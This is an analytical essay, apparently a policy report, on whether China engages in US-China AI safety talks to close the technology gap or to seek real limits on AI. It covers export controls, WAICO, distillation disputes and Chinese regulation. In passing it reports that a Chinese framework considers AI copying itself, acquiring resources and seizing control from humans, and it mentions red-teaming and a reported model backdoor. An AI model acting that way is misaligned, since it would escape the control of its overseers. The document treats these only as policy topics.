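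Both sides are asking for more than they did in 2024. The Americans have proposed the notification mechanism and the protocol on non-state actors, both of which would place obligations on Beijing. Xi has publicly asked for coordination and human control, which is more than Yang's delegation is known to have requested on safety, but he has not said what either would involve. His request about chips is much more specific. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit that its limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

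## What "instrumental" and "constraining" mean, and what would tell them apart

Beijing's conduct in Geneva and in 2026 fits more than one motive, and analysts often describe the competing explanations too loosely to test. The instrumental explanation is that Beijing engages on AI risk to gain something else, above all to close the capability gap between the best American and Chinese models and chips. The constraining explanation is that Beijing engages because it wants limits on AI development, including China's own.

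McGuire, who led US-China AI policy under Biden, gives the fullest statement of the instrumental account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, and is unlikely to make serious safety commitments or keep them. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two members of the research group Concordia AI, came out five days before the Geneva meeting and leans towards the constraining account. According to its summary, the Chinese government knows the risks of AI and is working on them, so international coordination is "quite possible". That is a weaker claim than the constraining account, because a government can recognise a danger and regulate it at home without wanting to negotiate limits with a rival.

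The constraining account is true if Beijing would join hypothetical talks that could produce limits on AI but could not bring it chips, information, prestige or calmer relations. The instrumental account is true if Beijing would join talks that could bring all those gains but no limits. Nobody can run this test, but both accounts could be true, since Beijing might be willing to join both kinds of talks.

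### Limits on whom

"Constrain" can mean that Beijing wants to limit Chinese AI, everyone's AI or only American AI. Beijing doesn't need a dialogue to limit Chinese companies. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects most progress to come this way, with each government acting for its own security whatever the other does. Such a government might still want talks, to learn how others test their models or to find out whether it is the only one being careful. Limiting everyone's AI does require talks, because a country that holds back alone loses ground. Limiting Chinese AI and limiting everyone's AI both fit the constraining account.

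One-sided restraint, meaning limits that would bind the United States more than China, fits the instrumental account. It is hard to recognise from public statements, because a call to keep AI under human control is compatible with all three aims. The text of an agreement may not reveal it either, because a limit on how powerful AI models can be could apply to both countries and still stop only the one that has reached it.

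McGuire's argument shows that a selfish motive can lead to a real agreement. If Chinese leaders saw a wide and growing American lead as a threat, he writes, they would probably welcome talks that put even modest limits on American AI. They would also be more likely to comply, for fear that Washington would catch them cheating and retaliate. Beijing would then accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the Americans.

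### What else Beijing might want

Relief from export controls would do most to close the capability gap, because it would give Chinese companies more computing power. Beijing could seek that relief by offering safety commitments in return. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) points out that a credible Chinese commitment to reducing AI risk would answer many of Washington's stated reasons for the controls. So a government that cared only about chips might adopt some real safety measures.

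Information about American work could also help China catch up, depending on what the Americans disclosed. Knowing how to test whether a model can design a pathogen might improve a Chinese model, whereas knowing which office in Washington handles model testing would not. Sheehan notes that testing for a capability can be very close to building it. He would accept some transfer of capability, and thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

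China's gap with the United States would also narrow if the United States slowed down and Chinese companies kept going. Prestige would not narrow the gap, and stable relations would not do so directly, though they might delay new export controls.

Very little may be enough to achieve these last two aims. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on the question in the Biden administration, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unenthusiastic at first about putting AI safety on the presidents' agenda, then gradually saw "no major downside". If Beijing saw so little downside, a slightly smoother summit could have been reason enough to agree. That motive would be instrumental, but it would not show that Beijing was using the talks to catch up.

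### How both accounts can be true

The officials and advisers involved in China's policy want different things. A diplomat in the Americas department may want a calm relationship, the industry ministry may want chips, and a scientist advising the delegation may fear losing control of AI, yet all three can support the same meeting. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi, since scholars influence how officials frame a problem and companies are not fully under Beijing's control. But only the leadership can approve talks that the two presidents have agreed, so the two accounts are best read as claims about the leadership's reasons. Scientists' worries are evidence for the constraining account only if people with power listen to them.

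Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the underlying problem the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know most about evaluating models tend to have little power, and the powerful agencies cannot do it well. Beijing still has no agency with a clear mandate to judge the risks of frontier AI. If an official proposes no limits, the reason may be that nobody has worked out what they should be.

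Motives may also differ from one risk to another. McGuire accepts that both countries share an interest in preventing terrorists from using a model to develop a biological weapon. A government can reduce this danger by restricting who gets a powerful model, while keeping the model for itself. Loss of control is harder to prevent, because the safest course may be not to build the model yet. Beijing could sincerely want cooperation against terrorists and still think mainly about chips when the Americans bring up loss of control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as starting to agree about the most catastrophic dangers, but governments can agree about a danger without agreeing to limit what they build.

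Finally, motives change. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) wrote that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. As Chinese companies catch up, Beijing needs American chips less and its own models become more dangerous, which could strengthen its wish for limits. Catching up could also make Beijing less cooperative. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026), a study of how states communicate their intentions, argues that a rising power has reason to cooperate while it is weak and may stop once it is strong.

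### The same question about Washington

Chinese analysts question American motives. Geopolitechs reports that some believe Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Others ask why the United States, if it is so worried about frontier AI, doesn't start by regulating its own companies.

McGuire wants Washington to hold talks on safety alone while tightening export controls to stretch its lead over China from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He believes this is the best way to get China to accept an agreement eventually, and he may be right. But a Chinese official who already suspects American motives could reasonably take the plan as confirmation that Washington uses safety talks instrumentally.

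Washington's apparent reasons for returning to talks in 2026 suggest that its motives can be as mixed as Beijing's. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, finds contradictions on both sides. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but treats Chinese frontier AI as a threat, while Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not publicly said what it wants from them.

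### What each account predicts

| | If the instrumental account is right | If the constraining account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations | Officials who handle trade, chips or relations with the United States | Officials and scientists who can discuss how to test and limit models |
| Demands | Looser export controls, joint research, limits that mostly bind Americans | Specific limits on both countries and ways to check them |
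| Domestic rules | Few rules that cost the leading Chinese developers time or capability | Rules that hold back dangerous Chinese models |
| Conduct when no foreigner is watching | Little safety work beyond what foreigners will see | The same testing and enforcement, whether or not anyone abroad hears of it |
| Response to a concession | Beijing takes it and asks for more, or loses interest in safety | Beijing matches it and discusses further limits |

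Geneva showed that delegations are a poor guide to China's motives. Demands are more useful, but Beijing would complain about export controls under either account. Chinese officials' response when Washington refuses to discuss chips is more revealing. If they go on to propose limits and ways of checking them, that is hard to explain under the instrumental account. If they only keep attending, they may just want good relations.

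Domestic rules are better evidence than diplomacy because Chinese companies have to keep following them after the talks end. But Beijing can also create institutions mainly for foreigners to see. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* raises this doubt about the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that China launched in Paris in February 2025. In its first months, the association dealt mostly with foreigners and had no budget or Chinese-language website of its own. The article adds that a larger domestic role would be stronger evidence that the leadership cares about frontier risks.

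Evidence of what Beijing does when outsiders aren't watching would be even more informative, but they rarely get it. The closest substitutes are documents written for Chinese readers, such as budgets, enforcement notices and instructions to companies.

Washington could test the two accounts by making a concession and seeing how Beijing responds. A large concession would be risky, because Washington cannot take back chips it has already sold. It could start with a smaller one, such as sharing a method for testing models or limiting one of its own uses of AI. If Beijing kept the benefit and offered nothing in return, that would be evidence against the constraining account, though weaker evidence if Chinese officials doubted that the American limit would last beyond the next election.

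### Costly signals

Any government can say that it cares about safety. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that a government would be unlikely to take unless it had the motive it claims. As Yoder explains, the act has to harm the interests of a government that is pretending. An honest government may lose little by the same act, or even benefit from it.

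Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of sending such a signal. Leaders can tie their hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by spending money in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies both ideas to AI. A public promise to test models ties a government's hands, while building test facilities or requiring developers to license their algorithms sinks costs. CSET also adds two more categories. "Installment costs" fall due over time, as when a government keeps verifying AI systems or accounting for the chips in its data centres. "Reducible costs" come at the start, but the government can recover them later, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret, since the research may pay for itself.

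Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that signals can reassure a distrustful rival if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder is less optimistic, for reasons that apply closely to China. A rising state has much to gain from faking goodwill, because its rival may otherwise try to stop its rise. An honest state may also hold back, since the gestures that would convince a rival, such as cutting its own forces, often make the honest state less secure. By the same logic, a Chinese government that truly feared AI might still refuse to delay a model while American companies went on building, and its refusal would look just like indifference.

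Yoder suggests that the stronger state can make faking less attractive by keeping up some pressure whatever the other side does. By this logic, a Chinese AI safety measure says more about China's motives if Beijing knows it will not get chips in return.

### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how much different kinds of evidence should count. Suppose that exactly one of the two accounts is true and that the odds are even. The probabilities that follow are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

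Suppose Beijing would send a delegation led by a diplomat with probability 0.8 under the instrumental account and 0.6 under the constraining one, because protocol favours a diplomat either way. If it does send one, an observer who began undecided, at 50 percent, should raise the probability of the instrumental account to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent, and so remain nearly undecided.

Suppose instead that Beijing orders a Chinese company to delay a frontier model and receives nothing in return. A government bent on catching up would hardly ever do this, so we can give the act a probability of 0.05 under the instrumental account. A government that wanted limits might also hesitate, for fear of falling behind, so we can give it only 0.3 under the constraining account. The probability of the constraining account then becomes 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.05), or 86 percent, because the act, though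 unlikely under both accounts, is six times as likely under the constraining one.

If both events happened, and they were independent given the motive, the probability of the constraining account would be 82 percent. The evidence about the diplomat barely affects that figure. If Beijing ordered no delay, the probability of the instrumental account would rise from 50 to only about 58 percent, because even a government that wanted limits would usually not have ordered a delay.

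Weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Four independent signs, each as strong as the diplomat-led delegation, would raise the probability of the instrumental account from 50 to 76 percent. Four newspaper articles based on the same American official's memory of Geneva count as one sign, so together they should raise it to 57 percent at most.

### Two hard cases

Suppose Beijing requires developers to submit their most capable models for review before release, and reviewers check both whether the models help with biological weapons and whether they criticize the Communist Party. Chinese regulation has developed in a similar way. According to Sheehan, regulators first built their registration and testing system to protect the state's control of information, and later used it for other purposes, including rules for companion chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China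 Can Step Back* argues that officials could easily adapt the review to restrict models for safety reasons. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

The review limits Chinese AI whatever its purpose, but it supports the constraining account only where it goes beyond what political control requires. A government would want to protect the Party under either account, and it doesn't need to talk to Washington to do so. Blocking a model that never criticises the Party but is good at designing pathogens would be strong evidence for the constraining account, while blocking one that is merely outspoken would be almost none. If the reason for a delay is unclear, the 0.05 in the calculation is too low. Raising it to 0.15 to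 allow for political motives cuts the probability of the constraining account after a delay from 86 to 67 percent.

The other hard case is a sincere proposal that would also slow the leading country. Chinese leaders, frightened by a new model, might propose that neither country train anything larger until scientists know how to control it. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, so the pause would hold back the Americans more. Washington would suspect a trick, and Yoder's work suggests that this suspicion would be reasonable even if the Chinese leaders were sincere, because a government that only wanted to slow the Americans would make the same proposal.

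The proposal is instrumental only if Beijing would not want the pause without the advantage it gives China. Washington could test this by asking for changes, such as inspections of Chinese data centres or a limit that would still hold after Chinese companies caught up. A government that feared the technology would have reason to accept some version of these terms, though it might resist inspectors for fear of spying. If Beijing rejected every version that bound Chinese companies and offered none of its own, the better explanation would be that it wanted one-sided restraint.

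## The case that China seeks to close the gap

McGuire's view that Beijing uses safety talks to catch up combines four claims that others usually make separately. Singer says the Chinese delegates in Geneva wanted export controls lifted. Tong Zhao says Beijing joins international discussions of AI to gain insight and influence. Some people in Washington think China is building its own institutions for governing AI to weaken the American position. McGuire adds that Beijing's priority is catching up. Each claim could be true without the others, and all four could be true even if Chinese leaders worry about the risks.

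### Relief from export controls

Beijing openly wants the controls lifted. Its diplomats ask for this in public, and Xi asked again when he visited Washington in September 2026. The dispute is over whether Beijing uses talks about AI risk to get them lifted.

The Geneva protest is the main evidence that China seeks to close the gap. Han also quotes a note from the month before the meeting, in which the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted that Beijing would prefer to talk about "the cooperative development of AI". This forecast makes it easier to believe a later, unsourced report on China-US Focus that Yang Tao's delegation proposed joint research, which would have helped Chinese laboratories catch up.

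Singer uses "chips for safety" to mean a deal in which Washington eases its controls on advanced chips in return for Beijing's promise of stronger safety measures. He wants Washington to reject any such deal in 2026, "just as it was rejected in 2024". His wording suggests that Beijing had offered one, but he gives no details, and he may mean only that before the delegations met, American officials had refused to bargain over chips.

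The public record supports the claim that China demanded relief from US restrictions in Geneva, but not yet the claim that it offered safety commitments in return. By protesting, the Chinese delegation showed that it wanted relief. An offer would also have shown what Beijing was willing to give up, and a serious one might have produced real limits on Chinese AI, whatever the motive.

Defenders of Beijing reply that every government brings its grievances to meetings. The Americans complained at Geneva about China's military use of AI, and nobody concludes that this was all they cared about. The reply is weaker because the Chinese could have raised export controls elsewhere. Biden and Xi had already agreed to separate consultations on them, and an American official told reporters before Geneva that Washington was open to another channel for discussing its technology restrictions. Yang's team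 may have raised the controls at Geneva because they were its priority, or because Chinese diplomats raise them everywhere.

A request for chips can also be related to safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says Chinese developers lack the best chips for training models, running them and evaluating their safety. A Chinese official could therefore argue that the export controls make Chinese models harder to test. But that argument would justify only a small number of chips, because testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it.

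By 2026 some Chinese experts wanted to keep chip exports out of the AI dialogue. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Agence France-Presse in May that leaving them to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He expected the new talks to cover more than those of 2024, including the effect of AI on jobs for young people. If Beijing followed his advice, it would give up the most obvious way of using the dialogue to get chips. But Sun is a scholar who does not speak for the government, and Beijing could still press for chips in the separate meetings.

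His colleague Xiao Qian asks for something that would be worth more to Beijing. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". This is a reasonable request, which she offers as a way to build confidence. But if the two sides met every few months, Washington would seldom have a good time to tighten its controls, and regular safety talks could become a partial freeze on new ones. A government that wanted to protect its chip supply would have good reason to keep such talks going. The idea failed its first test in November, when Washington tightened the controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen and Xi received Trump anyway.

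The strongest reply is that China appears to be ordering few of the American chips it is already allowed to buy. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, although he thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (AsiaOne). If Beijing wanted American chips badly enough to feign an interest in safety, it would probably buy the ones on offer.

Bessent gave no figures, and he was defending the administration's chip policy. The low number of orders is also compatible with a strong wish for relief from the controls. Beijing may want better chips than the H200, or a supply that Washington cannot cut off with its next rule. Companies that were renting more powerful chips in foreign data centres, a practice the November rule restricts, had less reason to buy the H200. And a government trying to make its own chips has more use for chip-making machines, which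 the controls have also covered since 2022. The low number of orders therefore suggests that Beijing will not accept American chips on just any terms, but it is weaker evidence of whether Beijing wants the controls as a whole to end.

### Insight and influence

Zhao told Han that insight and influence were a key reason for Beijing to join such discussions even if Washington refused to help it develop AI. He was describing what Beijing hopes to gain, and it may get less. Only technical insight would help China catch up, since knowing what American officials fear and plan is of little use to Chinese engineers.

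Officials in Geneva were poorly placed to reveal technical secrets. The Americans planned to explain safety tests and company commitments that the White House had already made public. Sheehan points out in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the Cyberspace Administration, which was in the Chinese delegation, is the main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. Its officials may have found it useful to ask the Americans how the tests worked. But the "expertise-authority gap" that Asia Society describes limited what they could learn, since officials who do not test models know few secrets about testing.

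Chinese engineers have better sources of technical information than the official talks. American developers publish research and descriptions of their safety tests, and anyone can download the open models. Scientists from both countries also meet unofficially. Xiao says that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, and a growing number of Track 2 talks already cover many technical questions about the misuse of AI. If American complaints about copying are right, Chinese companies can also learn a great deal by querying American models.

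Policy is harder to understand from a distance, so a meeting could help. A Chinese delegate might learn which risks worry the White House most, or whether the Treasury and the Commerce Department disagree about chips. Some of this is already public. Bessent had spoken openly about his differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, before playing them down after Shenzhen. American officials want the same kind of information about Beijing, so this motive is not unique to China.

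The risk of leaks would grow if model testers joined the talks. Singer wants the two sides to discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. But he thinks neither side should reveal how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised biological knowledge that goes into them. He evidently thinks a careless exchange could help the other side. Xiao's proposal for a joint technical working group that meets regularly would carry this risk, but somebody worried about badly tested models would propose the same thing. Bessent, whom nobody suspects of wanting to help Chinese companies catch up, has also suggested exchanging testing methods.

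Beijing has not used the talks for influence as energetically as Zhao's account suggests. Xiao complains that because Beijing has no public agenda, the United States shapes many of the proposed topics and much of the international discussion. A government that came mainly for influence would have tried to set more of the agenda itself. Zhao's claim about China's image is stronger, because Beijing can look responsible just by attending and speaking about human control.

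### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

Beijing has asked for the United Nations as a forum more consistently than any other. In the General Assembly each country has one vote, and most members are developing countries, which would gain from wider access to AI and have little to lose from rules for the companies that make it. The United States could expect to lose many votes on these questions, and a large majority against export controls would make the controls look less legitimate.

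Beijing sees no contradiction between giving the UN a central role in governing AI and holding its own talks with Washington. On 28 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for such a UN role and, in the same answer, described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Beijing proposed it in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said at the time that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global's *China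 launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them. The Beijing news site Qianlong reported that Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and several others signed at the end of the month.

There were 38 founding members by 9 November, when Guo announced that China had been the first to ratify the agreement (Xinhua). No G7 or EU country had joined when The Business Times published its opinion article *Waico* in the autumn.

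China says it wants the organisation to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the same three adjectives that appear in the Chinese readout from Geneva. Most of the organisation's announced work is about spreading the technology. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives, along with safe and ethical AI. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, adds exchanges of experience and technology, the alignment of national strategies, and joint research and teaching. Guo said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building up the abilities of developing countries.

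None of these tasks involves telling members what they may build. The organisation also could not give orders to the United States, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it. WAICO therefore cannot slow American laboratories down, so Beijing can hardly have founded it to restrain only the United States.

The organisation could still weaken the American position in other ways. The Business Times argues that it can shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. If members adopt guidelines that Chinese engineers wrote and train their officials on Chinese models, they will find it easier to keep buying from China. The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that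 China's models and its diplomacy support each other, and that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would have little effect without models that people abroad want to use. Customers abroad bring Chinese companies income and experience, so winning more of them would help to close the gap, though slowly.

WAICO also gives opponents of American export controls a place to criticise them. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official warned against "technological restrictions and unilateral coercive measures" at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 uses similar language. Iran is under American sanctions and needed no Chinese encouragement to say this, but Beijing benefits when other governments make its case.

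Beijing proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the United States created Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, at the end of that year, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az. The idea for WAICO therefore cannot have come from rivalry with Pax Silica, though Xiao reports that some in Washington see it as China's answer to the American initiative. The rivalry may have made Beijing keener to launch WAICO in 2026.

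China has also invited its rivals to join the organisation. Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, wrote in People's Daily before the Shenzhen summit that China would welcome the United States as a member, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Zerkalo.az, citing a Brussels outlet that relied on unnamed sources, says that Beijing also invited the European Commission. Beijing risked little with either invitation, since it could expect Washington to refuse. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the organisation more credibility by attending the signing. He called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

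Beijing says the UN should be the main forum, yet it founded WAICO outside the UN system. One explanation is that China will use any forum where the United States is weak. A more charitable explanation is that UN negotiations are slow and many developing countries want training and equipment now.

Beijing clearly uses global governance to gain influence and to isolate Washington over export controls. But this part of the instrumental argument is a better explanation of why China courts Indonesia and Ethiopia than of why it talks to the United States. If the goal were to make the UN or WAICO the centre of AI governance, a private dialogue between the two leading powers would get in the way. China's choices here still count somewhat against the constraining account, because a government that mainly wanted to limit dangerous models would probably not have built its first international AI organisation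 around spreading AI.

### Catching up as national strategy

In a 2017 national plan, the Chinese government set a goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030. It did so years before Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and before official talks on AI risk began, so the wish to catch up was not a reaction to either. China has since built a large AI industry. Xinhua puts the value of the country's core AI businesses in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion, and counts more than 6,200 AI companies.

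The controls gave Beijing another reason to make its own chips. Nvidia said in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data centre computing, and that its absence had helped competitors gain customers and developers (InfoCom). Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it wants to sell to China. At the Shanghai conference in July, Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which can link up to 8,192 of its AI processors to work as one computer. Linking many chips is a way to make up for the weakness of each one. An expert writing for Asia Society says Chinese companies have learned to manage the shortage of computing power.

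Beijing also protects the AI technology it already has. In 2026 it stopped the American company Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. An AFP report that mentions the blocked purchase blames the lack of cooperation after 2024 on China being "set on narrowing the US' lead". That explanation omits the White House's own lack of interest in talks during 2025.

### The dispute over distillation

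American officials say that Chinese companies have been catching up partly by copying. The suspected method is distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the new model some of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

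In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. The dispute intensified in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Xiao, people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close the model came to the best American ones, and Washington debated whether Chinese companies had distilled American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

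According to Xiao, the ministry responded to the threat of sanctions but did not address the technical question of who had copied what. Her summary is second-hand, and she works at a Chinese university. The White House's accusation is not proof either, and the companies would have to open their training data to settle the matter. Chinese organisations are also suspicious of American companies. China's national database of software flaws reported finding a backdoor (a hidden way in) in Claude, Anthropic's model, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

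Even if the American charge of distillation is correct, it shows what some Chinese companies did to compete. China's government could approve of or tolerate this copying and still fear what the resulting models can do. Distillation also makes the dialogue less useful for catching up, because a company with access to a leading American model can learn more from its answers than a diplomat could in Geneva.

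### The size of the gap

The estimated gap is smaller in models than in chips. McGuire and Anthropic's Amodei estimate that China is roughly six to twelve months behind in models. In chips, Bessent describes the gap as "many years", and McGuire's forecast of Chinese computing power also suggests a longer lag.

These estimates all come from people with a stake in the argument. Amodei competes with Chinese companies, McGuire wants tighter export controls, and Bessent was explaining why the existing ones work. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but its ability still has to be tested because a larger model is not always better. A lead measured in months can also mislead, because eight months of progress may improve ability much more in one year than in another.

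The two comparisons can both be true if Chinese companies use their computing power efficiently, learn from published work and perhaps copy. A country a few months behind in models but years behind in chips badly needs hardware and has little need for technical advice from American officials. That supports the claim that Beijing wants relief from export controls, and makes it less likely that it comes to the talks for technical secrets.

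### Whether concern for risk is a pretext

The claim that China wants to catch up is the best supported of the four. China is just as open about wanting relief from export controls, but the evidence that it seeks this relief through safety talks comes mostly from one day in 2024. The claim that it uses global governance to gain influence is also well supported, but is only loosely connected to the dialogue with the United States. The claim that Beijing attends the talks to gather information is plausible for information about policy but weak for information about technology.

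Calling China's concern a pretext also requires showing that Beijing would have little interest in the risks if the talks brought it nothing else. Its wish to catch up cannot show this. The United States wants to stay ahead just as badly, and Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could likewise believe that China's success in the competition would reduce the danger.

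The Chinese delegates in Geneva reportedly dismissed concerns about runaway AI. This also fits poorly with the claim that China uses safety as a pretext, because delegates doing so would have to pretend to care about it.

A pretext would be easier to maintain in 2026, when Chinese leaders talk about AI risk much more often. During his September visit to Washington, Xi both called for human control of AI and asked for looser export controls. This comes closest to what the pretext theory predicts, but there is no report that he offered one in return for the other. He did not need an AI dialogue to raise the subject of chips, because he could ask Trump directly.

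The evidence therefore supports a more modest version of the instrumental account, in which Beijing puts its own development first and takes whatever relief, standing or useful knowledge the talks offer. Its behaviour towards Washington can only partly show whether it would also accept limits that slowed its own companies. The rules it imposes on those companies at home are better evidence.

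## The case that China seeks limits on AI

China was regulating AI before there were any official talks at which it could present its rules. It issued binding rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021 and for chatbots in 2023, and Chinese companies have to follow them whether or not the US is paying attention. This domestic regulation is the best evidence that China seeks limits on AI. But most of it shows that Beijing worries about AI or controls how companies use it, not that it would stop them from building models that are too capable, which is what the talks the Americans wanted in Geneva would have required.

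### What Party and state bodies have written

The Communist Party's Central Committee held a plenum, or full meeting, in July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the resolution, in which the committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The quoted passage does not name a risk or an oversight agency, and *anquan*, the Chinese word translated as "safety", can also mean political security. Even so, many observers expected a Chinese institute that would test frontier models, according to AI Frontiers.

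In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi told them that the technology brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems to monitor it, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI would stay safe, reliable and controllable. He also spent much of the session on making China self-reliant in chips and basic software. A government can monitor a technology and prepare for emergencies while developing it as fast as possible, so his instructions fit either account of China's motives.

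The most explicit official text on runaway AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in September 2024. It includes the possibility that AI could one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. Chinese delegates in Geneva had reportedly dismissed such fears as academic four months earlier. The revised version of September 2025 makes preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. However, the framework is guidance and is not legally binding on companies.

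The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, found a commercial aim in an expert commentary that accompanied the revision. According to the commentary, the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. The framework is therefore weaker evidence of what China does when it isn't addressing foreigners. But the commercial aim doesn't show that China's concern about safety is insincere, since a company that wants customers to trust its products has a reason to make them safe.

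Other worries are harder to explain as an act meant for foreigners. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI causing mass unemployment has grown sharply in two years. He finds it in policy documents and state media and, as far as he can tell, among senior officials, who also worry about how anxious the public has become. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes policymakers in key departments grappling with the risks of their plan to spread AI through the economy, and groups of technical experts convened by TC260 to study those risks. Beijing has little reason to fake concern about unemployment at home, since it gives them no leverage over American chip policy.

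In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to speed up work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, says in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Chen's essay addressed some existential risks and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports that he had also warned of threats to political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. The same minister can therefore worry both about losing control of AI and about AI weakening the Party's control of the country.

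The evidence that Chinese leaders are concerned about AI is strong, and it is strongest for their concerns about unemployment and political disorder. Some official texts suggest that they also worry about runaway AI, but these texts do not show how leaders rank that concern against economic growth.

### The comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents to test whether the two countries worry about the same things. They left out international declarations to focus on what each side tells its own public. The collection includes regulations, technical standards, company reports and two proposals by Chinese scholars for an AI law. Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and picked out 430 passages, which they sorted by the risk discussed and the remedy proposed, using a modified CSET classification. Two of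 them then independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
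| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

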